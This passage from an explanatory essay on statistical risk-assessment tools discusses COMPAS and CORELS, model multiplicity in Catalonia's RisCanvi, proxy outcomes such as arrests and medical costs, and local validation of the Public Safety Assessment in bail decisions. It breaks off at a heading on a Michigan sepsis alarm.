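If a few facts predict as well as a secret formula, a court gives up little accuracy by insisting on a formula that anyone can read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has made this case for years. She and her colleagues built CORELS, a program that sorts people into groups by comparing them with similar past offenders and produces a short list of if-then rules. Duke Today's *Opening the Lid on Criminal Sentencing Software* (2017) reports that they publish the program's details and use open data. For the Florida data, the rules predict a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. They predict no arrest for everyone else. Route Fifty reports that these rules, which would fit on a business card, did as well as COMPAS.

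Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that transparency should come before the dispute over fairness, since researchers can hardly judge whether a formula is fair if they have to guess what it contains. When the news organisation ProPublica analysed COMPAS for racial bias, it assumed that the score changes linearly with age. Rudin and colleagues partly reconstructed the formula and concluded that the relationship is curved, contrary to what the tool's creator had stated. After subtracting this age curve, they found that the score need not depend on race.

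Secrecy also makes errors harder to correct. Rudin and colleagues discuss a prisoner named Rodríguez, whom a parole board turned down on the basis of a COMPAS score that officials had miscalculated. A prisoner who suspects such a mistake can dispute an answer on the form, but without the weights he cannot show how much it changed the score, whereas he could recalculate a score from the two-fact bail table himself.

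The *Harvard Data Science Review* published the article in 2020 with invited responses. Brandon Garrett, a law professor at Duke, welcomed it, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Justice in Forensic Algorithms*. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova agreed that transparency matters but thought it insufficient. Her response, *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment*, points out that officials make the decisions and that risk is only one thing they consider. The rest of the decision has no equation, so publishing the risk formula leaves most of it hidden. This limits what a readable formula can achieve, but it doesn't weaken the case for having one. Rodríguez could have corrected his score, and the board could still have refused him without explaining how much the score had counted.

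### What a long interview adds and costs

A short formula can leave people with no way to lower their own scores. Under the bail table, someone who has missed four court dates keeps ten points for life, and the total falls only with age. The LSI-R and similar interviews also record things that can change. An officer who knows that a man is 24 and has three convictions can judge roughly how closely to supervise him, but needs the longer assessment to choose between a drug programme and a job placement, even if the extra information does not improve the forecast.

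The interview may not be necessary for prediction. In *The Predictive Accuracy of the LSI-R in Female Forensic Inpatients*, researchers filled in the LSI-R from patients' files alone and predicted new convictions about as well as studies that had used interviews. The files varied in detail, and women in secure hospitals differ from most people on probation, so the finding is only suggestive.

Every question also gives someone a chance to refuse, guess or lie. *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* reports that COMPAS asks how many of a person's friends take illegal drugs and whether a parent has ever been in jail. Greene and colleagues report that about 10% of the prisoners whom researchers approached while developing one version of COMPAS declined to take part. They also describe a Pennsylvania questionnaire that asked parolees to say yes or no to whether they had ever had a drug or alcohol problem,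 without defining "problem". COMPAS checks for answers that look dishonest or incoherent, but it cannot supply the true answers. Long assessments are also hard to repeat. Prisons in Catalonia are supposed to use a 43-item tool called RisCanvi every six months, but Singh and Castillo found that most prisoners went longer between assessments and that complete assessments were reliably available only near the end of a sentence.

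Assessors may also disagree, and in Duwe and Rocque's Minnesota test this could lower the AUC by 0.05 compared with automated scoring. Jung and colleagues found a gap of the same size between five-input rules and random forests that used all the inputs. The two studies predicted different outcomes, so the comparison is only a rough one, but inconsistent scoring can evidently reduce accuracy about as much as discarding most of the inputs. By adding ten questions that depend on an interviewer's opinion, an agency could make its forecasts worse.

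Extra inputs can make a forecast worse even when clerks record them perfectly. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that adding a person's neighbourhood can improve a forecast of arrest but worsen a forecast of crime, because police arrest more people in heavily patrolled areas.

### Equally accurate formulas, different risk levels

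Two tools can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about a particular person. Greene and colleagues cite the Iowa case *State v. Gordon* (2018), in which a pre-sentence report used two tools to rate one man's risk of a new sexual offence. SOTIPS rated him high risk, and Static-99R rated him average risk. Researchers call the existence of many equally good formulas "model multiplicity".

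Singh and Castillo (2026) measured how often it changes a person's result. They studied RisCanvi, the tool used in Catalan prisons, so their figures come from outside the United States. They defined recidivism as a return to prison under a new sentence within five years. From 17,542 releases they built scoring formulas with whole-number weights, the kind most American tools use. On people released in 2019, the best formula did about as well as CatBoost, a much more complex machine-learning method. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages correctly classified among people who did and did not return, was 70.0%, compared with 70.7% for CatBoost.

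They then collected 78 formulas that were nearly as accurate as the best one and had similar gaps in error rates between groups. All 78 gave the same result for nearly 70% of the 1,881 people released in 2019. For the other roughly 560 people, the results differed, so the outcome depended on which formula the prisons adopted. Two randomly chosen formulas gave the same result for a randomly chosen person 91% of the time.

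The formulas could have disagreed much more. If *r* of *K* formulas are wrong about someone, *r*(*K* − *r*) pairs disagree about that person. Suppose each of 78 formulas is wrong 35% of the time and their errors are spread as evenly as possible over the population. Two of them would then agree only 54% of the time. The Catalan formulas agreed far more often because they tended to be wrong about the same people, and most of their disagreements concerned people close to the cut-off. Other researchers have found more disagreement in the COMPAS data. Singh and Castillo suggest that their requirements, such as a rule that progress in prison must never raise a score, may have left fewer formulas to choose from.

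The weights varied much more than the predictions did. Because the 43 inputs overlap, two equally accurate formulas can give the same factor very different weights. This does not make the rankings less accurate, but it is a problem for a tool that is supposed to reward effort. Singh and Castillo warn that if an agency updates its formula between two assessments, a prisoner's progress may disappear from the score because the new formula gives less weight to whatever improved.

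A short formula has fewer weights to vary, but each weight affects more people. In the bail table, a 40-year-old who has missed three court dates has 11 points and must post bail. If the designers had rounded the weight for that age group to 1 instead of 2, he would have 10 points and be released without bail, as would everyone else aged 31 to 50 with the same record.

Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the formulas produces, because they hold that doubt should favour the accused. Compared with a single scoring formula, this reduced the false positive rate from 43% to 28% but raised the false negative rate from 17% to 31%. Balanced accuracy hardly changed, so the policy mostly trades false positives for false negatives, as a higher cut-off would. Its advantage is that it benefits people whose scores differ between formulas.

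Greene and colleagues want developers to build every reasonable version of a tool and report how widely one person's scores vary across versions. They suggest that if the scores vary too much, the right choice may be not to use the tool. This test does not require waiting years to see who reoffends. It would detect less of the variation in scores from a long interview tool, because rerunning formulas on the same answers cannot show that another interviewer would have written down different ones.

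## The outcome a tool is trained to predict

Developers have to fit a formula to an event that somebody recorded. No agency has a list of everyone who committed a crime last year, so developers use arrests, convictions or prison admissions. Insurers cannot look up which patients most need care, but they know what each patient cost. These records take much the same form across the country, so a company can build one formula from millions of cases and sell it almost anywhere. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) cites industry estimates that health systems and insurers apply commercial tools of this kind to about 200 million people in the United States each year. Confidential interviews about offending, or a medical examination for every patient, would measure crime and illness more directly, but they would cost more. A formula fitted to the cheaper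 records can predict the recorded event accurately and still be wrong about what officials wanted to know.

### Arrest, conviction and return to prison

Before a crime appears in a recidivism study, a victim reports it or a patrol finds it, an officer decides whether to make an arrest, a prosecutor decides whether to charge, and a court convicts and sentences. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes this process as a funnel, with fewer cases left at each stage.

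| Measure | Who has to act | Main distortion |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | Police | Counts some innocent people and misses crimes that police never hear of or solve |
| New conviction | Police, prosecutor and court | Misses the same crimes, along with cases that prosecutors drop |
| Return to prison | All of these, or officials who revoke supervision | Misses crimes that end in a fine or probation, and may count broken supervision rules |

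The same formula can appear more or less accurate depending on the outcome used to measure it. The hypothetical tool described earlier flagged 420 people, and police rearrested 280 of them, so its PPV for rearrest was 67%. If courts convicted 180 of those 280, its PPV for reconviction would be 43%.

Federal officials have planned a reconviction measure for PATTERN, the prison tool. The argument for using convictions instead of arrests is that an arrest requires only probable cause. But courts convict only people whom police have caught, so convictions leave out the crimes that police missed. Convictions also reflect pressure on defendants. Issues in Science and Technology's *What is “Fair”?* (2018) reports strong evidence that people in jail awaiting trial plead guilty at considerably higher rates than people on release. A high score that leads to detention can therefore help produce a conviction,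 which raises the person's score if they are arrested again.

Zilka and colleagues estimated how much the tools' reliance on arrests affects racial differences in scores. They calculated scores for 10,000 people in the arrest records of Harris County, Texas, on four tools: the Public Safety Assessment's scales for new arrests and new violent arrests, Virginia's pretrial tool, and OGRS3, a British tool that predicts reconviction. Black people scored higher than White people of the same sex, age band and arrest record by only 0.5% to 2.8% of each tool's range.

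The researchers then estimated the crimes that had led to no arrest, using national surveys in which people report their own drug use and drink-driving and victims describe other offences. Dividing arrests by the arrest rate gives the number of crimes, so if 2% of one group's drug offences and 4% of another's end in arrest, ten arrests imply 500 offences in the first group and 250 in the second. After Zilka and colleagues matched people on estimated offending instead of arrests, the gap between Black and White people grew to between 4.5 and 11.0 points. An 11-point gap is a little over half a point on a scale from 1 to 6, enough to move some people across a cut-off. The size of this gap is uncertain because the researchers applied national arrest rates to one county and had to simulate who committed the extra crimes. The figures also don't settle whether conviction is the fairer measure,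 because OGRS3, which had the smallest gap in the first comparison, also uses different facts from the other three tools.

Many tools predict an arrest for any offence, including minor and drug offences. Some legal scholars would rather have them predict arrests for violent offences, partly because judges care more about violence and partly because police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for it. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested the second reason on about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016, each with one victim and one offender. Within a state, police arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested White offenders at higher rates, the reverse of the usual pattern for drug offences,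 mainly because arrest rates were lower in places where Black people made up more of the offenders. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police there may put fewer resources into less serious violence against Black victims, or that residents may trust the police too little to cooperate.

Violent arrests are therefore a less biased measure than drug arrests in some respects, but whether a violent crime leads to an arrest still depends on where it happened and what kind it was. Fogliato and colleagues warn that tools can severely underestimate reoffending by people whose crimes seldom lead to arrest, such as sex offenders. Their data also leave out unreported crimes.

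*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) attempts to measure the same problem in the Florida data behind the dispute over COMPAS's error rates. It puts the gap in recorded recidivism between otherwise similar Black and White defendants at 12.42% to 19.01%, depending on the method, and treats this as a strong indication of bias in arrests. But the gap may partly reflect differences in crime, because defendants with similar files may live in neighbourhoods with different amounts of crime as well as policing, and the files do not separate the two.

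### Missing court and fleeing

Courts record missed dates more reliably than police record crimes, but officials can misread what a missed date means. Some defendants leave the state to avoid trial, while others mix up the day or cannot leave work. Economists and lawyers often call both "flight risk". A text message might bring the second group to court, whereas a judge might consider detention for the first. A score that counts both as the same event cannot help the judge choose between these responses.

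The factors that predict a missed court date suggest that many absences are ordinary ones rather than flight. New York City judges used to receive a recommendation based on a six-item checklist, which asked, among other things, whether the defendant had a phone, a local address, and a full-time job or course. People without a phone or a fixed address are harder to remind. A large study of the city's bail decisions found that police rearrested 62.7% of the released defendants whom a formula had rated most likely to miss court, which suggests that many of them stayed in the area. Courts would have a better measure of flight if they recorded whether people came back within a few weeks, but few tools have such data to train on.

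### Outcomes that nobody sees

Bail data also lack outcomes for detained defendants, a gap researchers call the selective labels problem. Jung and colleagues had to estimate the missing outcomes.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical files. The judge releases the 60 who have a relative in the courtroom and detains the other 40. Six of the 60 miss a court date, so a formula that uses only the files will forecast a 10% risk for all 100. If having a relative there made no difference, the forecast is right and releasing everyone would lead to 10 missed dates. If the 40 would have missed court 40% of the time, releasing everyone would lead to 22. The records are the same in both cases, because the 40 were in jail and could not miss a date. Testing the formula on more released defendants would not expose the error, because the forecast is right for them either way.

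Developers can estimate what detained defendants would have done if released, but every method depends on assumptions that nobody can verify, as *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) points out. These estimates are needed only when a formula would release someone whom the judge detained. If it would detain someone whom the judge released, the record shows what detention would have prevented.

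### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues built *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2018) around this asymmetry. They began with 758,027 defendants who faced a release decision in New York City after arrests between 2008 and 2013, and trained a machine-learning formula on age, current charge and criminal record. Because state law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would return to court, the formula predicted missed court dates. The paper calls these "crime" for convenience, so its headline figures on crime in the city measure missed court dates.

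Judges released 73.6% of defendants, and 15.2% of those released missed court. Among the 1% whom the formula rated riskiest, they released 48.5%, and more than half of those released missed court. These releases were not necessarily mistakes, because the judges might have known the risk and thought it did not justify jail.

To test this, Kleinberg and colleagues sorted judges into five groups by leniency. Within one courthouse, month and weekday, the judge who hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the most lenient group released 829 and the next group 763. The researchers took the 829, whose behaviour was on record, and removed the 66 with the highest risk scores. The second group of judges had detained 66 more defendants than the first by their own judgment, so the researchers could compare the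 two results without guessing what anyone in jail would have done.

The second group's extra detentions reduced missed court dates by 9.9%. Detaining the 66 highest-scoring people instead would have reduced them by 20.1%. Using the scores, the judges could have achieved the same 9.9% reduction with about 28 extra detentions instead of 66. All 66 detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. Across the four stricter groups, the formula would have needed on average 48% as many extra detentions as the judges for the same reduction.

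The comparison would be misleading if the lenient judges were unusually good at spotting hidden risk, since the people they released would then be safer than their files suggested. Kleinberg and colleagues tested for this by training a formula only on the lenient judges' releases. It predicted the behaviour of people released by stricter judges about equally well, so the lenient judges probably had no such advantage.

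They also simulated a policy in which the formula made every decision. The policy would have released some people whom judges had detained, and the researchers assumed these people would behave like released defendants with similar files. The table gives the results for 1,000 defendants.

| | Detained | Missed court dates |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Formula, same number detained | 264 | 85 |
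| Formula, same number of missed dates | 154 | 113 |

The formula thus reduced missed dates by about 25% or detention by about 42%. Neufeld cited this estimate in defence of the tools. The figures depend on guesses about detained people, so Kleinberg and colleagues also tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone whom the most lenient judges detained would have missed court. Under that assumption, the reduction in missed dates was about 58% as large, and the reduction in detention about 44% as large. Most of the gain came from detaining high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes were known. In a separate set of 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties, the formula reduced missed dates and new arrests by 18.8%, or detention by 24.5%.

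The simulation assumes that judges would obey the formula, and it simplifies each bail decision to release or detention, although many judges set a sum of money and must also guess whether the defendant can pay. The machine-learning formula's gains were 25% larger than those of ordinary regression, with the greatest advantage among the riskiest defendants, so a simple points table might achieve smaller gains.

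Judges may also care about outcomes other than the one the formula predicts. The formula that predicted missed court dates would have reduced new arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3% with the same number of people detained. A formula trained on those arrests, with the same data and the same number detained, would have reduced them by 57.3%. How much a county gains from a tool therefore depends heavily on which outcome the tool is trained to predict.

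Later research is more cautious about judges' mistakes. Rambachan (2024) estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic errors in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. This estimate does not establish how the remaining judges perform. Comparing judges also reveals little about defendants whom every judge would detain. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) derives upper and lower limits on misconduct if New York released everyone, instead of a single forecast.

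### Medical cost as a measure of need

Health researchers can check a substitute outcome, such as what an insurer paid, against laboratory results and diagnoses that show how ill a patient was. Criminologists have no comparable record of offending to check theirs against.

Obermeyer and colleagues made this check at a large academic hospital that used a commercial tool to choose patients for a programme offering extra nursing attention and appointments to people with complex needs. The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients between 2013 and 2015. The tool used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medicines and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost in the next year. The programme automatically identified patients in the top 3% of scores and referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who decided whether to enrol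 them.

At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same scores. Yet the tool was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The tool could predict cost accurately and still rank Black patients as healthier than they were because they cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All of the patients had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work, distrust of the health system and how doctors treat Black patients.

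To estimate how many people this affected, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No tool could fully reproduce this result, because the exercise used patients' actual health in the year being forecast. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new formulas on the same kind of data, each to predict a different outcome. The table shows whom each formula placed in the top 3%, and how much of the total cost and illness those patients accounted for.

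| Outcome the formula predicts | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients, but the formula predicted cost somewhat less accurately. Because the programme was partly meant to save money, a hospital could reasonably prefer the middle row of the table.

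Doctors did little to correct the scores. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled, about the same as the 18.3% expected from choosing at random among patients with similar scores.

When Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, it repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested predicting an outcome that combined health with cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They began working unpaid with the manufacturer on a version for wider use.

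The company's public response was less cooperative. The product was Impact Pro, from UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* reports that on 25 October 2019 New York's insurance and health regulators told the company to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum called the researchers' conclusions "misleading" and said that the model predicted cost very well and was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients. The model did predict cost well, but that is also how the researchers explained the bias. The defence that doctors had other information is weaker because doctors with access to it did not choose a noticeably different group.

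The industry normally used cost-based tools. Obermeyer and colleagues note that when the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used tools in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The consulting firm Milliman tested its MARA models for similar bias in 2020. Those models leave out a patient's past costs so that unnecessary treatment does not inflate the score. Leaving out past costs changes the inputs, whereas Obermeyer and colleagues changed the outcome being predicted. A formula that ignores past spending but predicts future spending would still rank patients by what insurers are likely to pay for them.

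Even an accurate measure of illness may not identify the patients who would gain most from extra care. Hospitals assume that the sickest will, but a nurse's weekly call may do more for someone with uncontrolled diabetes than for someone with five well-managed conditions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that rules based on each person's expected benefit may be better than ranking people by risk. To estimate that benefit, a hospital would have to compare similar patients who did and did not receive the extra care, and its claims records alone would not show why some had been left out.

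## One formula in many places: scale and local validation

Researchers designed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) as a single bail tool for courts across the country. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now Arnold Ventures, paid for its development and lets courts use it for free. Kentucky was the first to use it, in July 2013. By winter 2018 more than 38 state and local jurisdictions had adopted it, according to DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues in *The Public Safety Assessment*, the first outside test of the tool.

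### Nine facts and three results

Staff look up nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, and seven items from the adult criminal record. The tool leaves out race, sex, schooling, work and housing. It scores the risks of missing court and of a new arrest from 1 to 6, and uses a yes-or-no flag for the risk of a new violent arrest.

The table applies the points in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the organisation that supports courts using the tool. The invented defendant is a 22-year-old man arrested for car theft. He is awaiting trial on another charge, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year. A dash means the fact does not count towards that result.

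| Fact | Missed court | New arrest | Violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or under | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge not violent | – | – | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No felony conviction | – | 0 | – |
| No violent conviction | – | 0 | 0 |
| One missed date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| No older missed date | 0 | – | – |
| No past jail or prison sentence of 14 days or more | – | 0 | – |
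| Points | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result | 4 on the scale | 5 on the scale | No flag |

If police had arrested him for an assault instead, his violence total would be 4, the lowest that produces a flag.

The points are the same everywhere, but each place writes its own matrix to turn the two scores into recommended conditions of release. In Bernalillo County, New Mexico, which includes Albuquerque, the matrix recommends the closest of four levels of monitoring for this man. Another county could attach lighter conditions to the same scores. *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment* (Severson and Ferguson, 2024) reports that, of 862 released defendants with this pair of scores, 30% missed court and 27% faced a new charge.

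### Why dropping the interview helped the tool spread

Early bail tools depended on information about a defendant's life outside court. The first, from the Vera Institute of Justice in 1961, covered jobs and family ties. Kentucky adopted it in 1976 and replaced it in 2006 with a tool that still involved an interview and counted housing and work. An interview tool needs trained staff at the jail whenever police bring people in, while the PSA needs someone to search court and criminal records. DeMichele and colleagues expected this to let staff assess more people in less time and speed up release. Leaving out jobs and housing also partly answered the complaint that bail tools penalise poverty.

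Another advantage of a records-only tool is that a county can test it on old cases before any judge sees a score. In *Validation and Predictive Bias Testing of the Public Safety Assessment*, DeMichele, Tueller and colleagues (2023) scored 6,437 jail bookings from 2017 and 2018 in Pierce County, Washington, by linking jail, court and state criminal records. Counties can seldom test an interview tool on old cases, because nobody recorded the answers.

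The scores depend on accurate records. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) bars staff from adding up the points by hand, but someone still has to find and enter the facts. Faddoul, Ruhrmann and Lee (2020), in *A Risk Assessment of a Pretrial Risk Assessment Tool*, blame data entry for an inaccurate low-risk score given to a San Francisco defendant who committed a murder after release on bail. The foundation at first kept the points secret and made pilot sites sign non-disclosure agreements. It has since published the points, so defendants can at least check the arithmetic.

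### The data behind the formula

The developers of the Public Safety Assessment considered only datasets that other researchers had already used to build or test a bail tool. They gathered nine, containing 1,515,051 cases, and studied the 746,525 in which a court had released the defendant. They tested 960 possible risk factors and kept nine. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the state and local cases came from 189 counties and cities in Colorado, Connecticut, Florida, Kentucky, Ohio, Maine and Virginia.

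About 900,000 of the cases came from the federal system, which handles a different mix of crimes, including immigration offences. The developers of the federal courts' bail tool had judged federal defendants unusual enough to need a separate formula. The size of the national dataset is therefore weak evidence that the PSA suits a county court in Washington, New Mexico, Georgia or Texas, since those states supplied no state or local cases.

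Kentucky was an easier test, since all 120 of its counties had contributed data. The study was only partly independent, because the foundation also supplied the Kentucky test data and the developers had already matched defendants to their criminal records. The table shows the Kentucky results beside those from four counties. The AUCs for violent arrest are for the underlying points scale, before the tool reduces it to a flag.

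| Place | Released cases | AUC: missed court | AUC: new arrest | AUC: violent arrest | Base rates, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, 2013–14 | 164,597 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 15%, 11%, 1% |
| Fulton County, Georgia, 2017–18 | Over 20,000 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 16%, 24%, 7% |
| Thurston County, Washington, 2017–18 | 3,066 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 25%, 17%, 4% |
| Pierce County, Washington, 2017–18 | 4,111 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 33%, 29%, 8% |
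| Bernalillo County, New Mexico, 2017–23 | 22,387 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 25%, 19%, 5% |

The Fulton and Thurston figures come from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Research*, which concludes that the consistency of such results should give officials confidence. The AUCs are fairly consistent, though modest, and the tool ranks people better than chance in all five places. The base rates vary much more, and the violent arrest rate in Pierce County was nearly eight times Kentucky's.

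### The same score in different places

The next table shows the share of released defendants whom police arrested again at each new-arrest score.

| New-arrest score | Kentucky | Pierce County |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 19% |
| 2 | 7% | 25% |
| 3 | 11% | 28% |
| 4 | 15% | 36% |
| 5 | 20% | 39% |
| 6 | 26% | 45% |

People with the lowest score in Pierce County were about as likely to be rearrested as people with a 5 in Kentucky. For the invented man, who has a 5, the forecast would be 20% in Kentucky and 39% in Pierce County. The Pierce study covered only felony cases, which may explain some of the gap. But Bernalillo County also uses the PSA only for felonies, and only about 8% of people with the lowest score there had a new charge.

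The violence flag shows how much of this comes from base rates alone. The two studies' figures imply that in both places the flag picked out 18% of the people whom police later arrested for violence and 6% to 7% of everyone else, so it separated the two groups about equally well. But violent arrests were much more common in Pierce County, where 21% of flagged defendants and 7% of the rest had one, compared with 3% and 1% in Kentucky. A judge who had learned in Kentucky that the flag was nearly always a false alarm would be wrong to assume the same in Pierce County.

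Court procedure can change base rates even if defendants behave as before. Someone with a 5% chance of missing any one hearing has a 14% chance of missing at least one of three and a 34% chance of missing at least one of eight. Pierce County told researchers that its courts had required many appearances in 2017 and 2018, and it has since reduced the number. In Bernalillo County the share of defendants who missed court rose from 19.7% before the Covid pandemic to 29.7% during it and 33.5% afterwards. Severson and Ferguson think the main cause was a state Supreme Court order of March 2022 requiring status hearings for defendants who were not in custody. New charges did not rise significantly. The AUC for missed court was 0.66, against 0.64 in an earlier study that ended in March 2020, so the tool still ranked people about as well as before, but predicted percentages based on 2019 data would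 have been far too low.

Places also differ in how people acquire a record. A past sentence of 14 days or more adds two points to the new-arrest total. A shoplifter in a county where judges give 30 days in jail will have those points for life, but one in a county where judges prefer probation will not. Researchers in an unnamed large jurisdiction tried counting only the past one to ten years of criminal history. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research reports that this reduced the share of Black people with high scores without making the forecasts less accurate.

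Outcome records have gaps too. Researchers in Kane and McLean counties, Illinois, had no statewide criminal records, so they could not count every new arrest. A county without such records will underestimate its defendants' risk, and by more if many of them live near the county line.

Some of the nine factors may not predict anything in a particular place. In both Kentucky and Bernalillo County, being 22 or under had almost no correlation with a new arrest or charge. Age could still help when combined with other factors, because young people have had less time to build up a record. But when Severson and Ferguson tested the factors together in a random forest, age was among the least useful. Without the two points for age, the invented man would score 4 instead of 5, and Bernalillo County's matrix would recommend one level less monitoring. Severson and Ferguson suggest that the county may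 need to rescore age locally. But jurisdictions using the PSA must count all nine factors, so a county that changed one would no longer be using the standard tool.

### Calibration by race

In Kentucky the PSA's errors by race ran in opposite directions for missed court dates and new arrests. Among people with the lowest missed-court score, 11.4% of Black defendants and 6.7% of White defendants missed court, so the score understated the risk for Black defendants. The gap disappeared by a score of 4. For new arrests the difference was smaller and reversed, with 8.9% of Black defendants and 11.4% of White defendants rearrested at a score of 3. The missed-court score also ranked White defendants' risk more accurately (AUC 0.66) than Black defendants' (AUC 0.61).

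DeMichele and colleagues found no significant racial differences in Pierce County, but their test could easily have missed one. They called a difference significant only if a gap that large had less than a 0.1% probability of arising by chance. They justified this strict standard by the size of the dataset, but it suits Kentucky's 164,597 cases better than Pierce County's 4,111, only 914 of which involved Black defendants. In Pierce County, they also compared White defendants with all people of colour as one group.

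*Pretrial Assessments* (2024), a list from the National Association of Pretrial Services Agencies (NAPSA), includes nine PSA validations and marks only San Francisco's, from 2021, as having found racial bias. One of the nine did not test for it. The list marks Kentucky's 2020 validation "No" despite the gaps in missed-court rates there, so a one-word verdict can leave out a lot.

Even a large county may have too few cases to validate a formula locally. Bernalillo County's study included 1,690 Black defendants, for whom the violence flag had an AUC of 0.53, with a confidence interval of 0.47 to 0.59. The researchers therefore could not rule out that the flag was no better than guessing.

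### Why small counties cannot check

Suppose a county releases 250 people a year, 25 of them with a new-arrest score of 5, and police rearrest five of those 25. The observed rate is 20%, but with so few people the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 39%. The county could not tell whether it resembled Kentucky, at 20%, or Pierce County, at 39%. To narrow the margin to five percentage points either way, it would need about 250 people with that score, or ten years of cases. NAPSA recommends repeating a validation every two or three years, and by the tenth year some of the cases would predate several changes in court policy.

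Small places can pool their data, but most of the records pooled in New Mexico could not be used. By December 2025, 12 of the state's 13 judicial districts were using the PSA. Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) received 53,268 cases from six of these districts for *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* but could use only 10,872, from two. Los Alamos County supplied 74 cases. Jail release logs were missing for at least 40% of cases, and some of the other logs were handwritten or badly scanned. Race was unknown for 65% of the people in the final sample, so the researchers could not test for racial bias.

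The missed-court score worked as intended in the two districts with usable records, where the share of people who missed court rose from 10% at a score of 1 to 52% at a score of 6. But 79% of defendants in one district appeared in court, compared with 65% in the other. Three-quarters of the cases came from the first district, so a pooled table of risks would mostly describe that district and probably be too optimistic for the other. Severson and colleagues recommend that the state keep using the tool while it improves its records. Meanwhile, judges in the remaining districts are using scores that nobody has been able to check locally. Wisconsin courts also used COMPAS before the state had completed its own validation.

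### What recalibration can fix

If a borrowed tool ranks people well but its percentages are wrong, a county can recalibrate it by substituting its own percentages. Suppose Counties A and B each release 1,000 people with the same spread of scores. County B sends text reminders and holds fewer hearings, so half as many people miss court there at each score as in County A.

| Score | People in each county | Missed court in county A | Missed court in county B |
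|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 500 | 50 (10%) | 25 (5%) |
| Middle | 300 | 90 (30%) | 45 (15%) |
| High | 200 | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) |

A middle score means a 30% risk in county A and 15% in county B. The AUCs, 0.72 and 0.69, barely reflect this difference. If both counties supervise anyone with a risk of 25% or more, county B will supervise 500 people using county A's percentages, but only 200 using its own. Recalibration would spare 300 people from supervision without changing anyone's score.

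Rescaling the scores would not help the tool distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) explains why using the likelihood ratio, which is the share of people with the event who score above a given cut-off, divided by the false positive rate. Like the AUC, this ratio does not change if the rescaling keeps people in the same order. It is a little under 3 for Kentucky's violence flag, and assigning new percentages to the scores cannot raise it.

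The same weakness was more obvious in Pierce County's missed-court score. Seven in ten released defendants scored between 2 and 5, and the shares who missed court at scores 2, 3, 4 and 5 were 33%, 36%, 31% and 37%. Recalibration would give nearly all of them a risk of about one in three, which would be more accurate than four different scores, but a judge would learn little from it.

Any flaws in local records also carry over into the new percentages. If Kane County recalibrated with data that left out arrests elsewhere in Illinois, its forecasts would match its records but still be too low. A single new table would not remove a racial gap like Kentucky's either, because the average of 11.4% and 6.7% is wrong for both groups.

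### A sepsis alarm at Michigan

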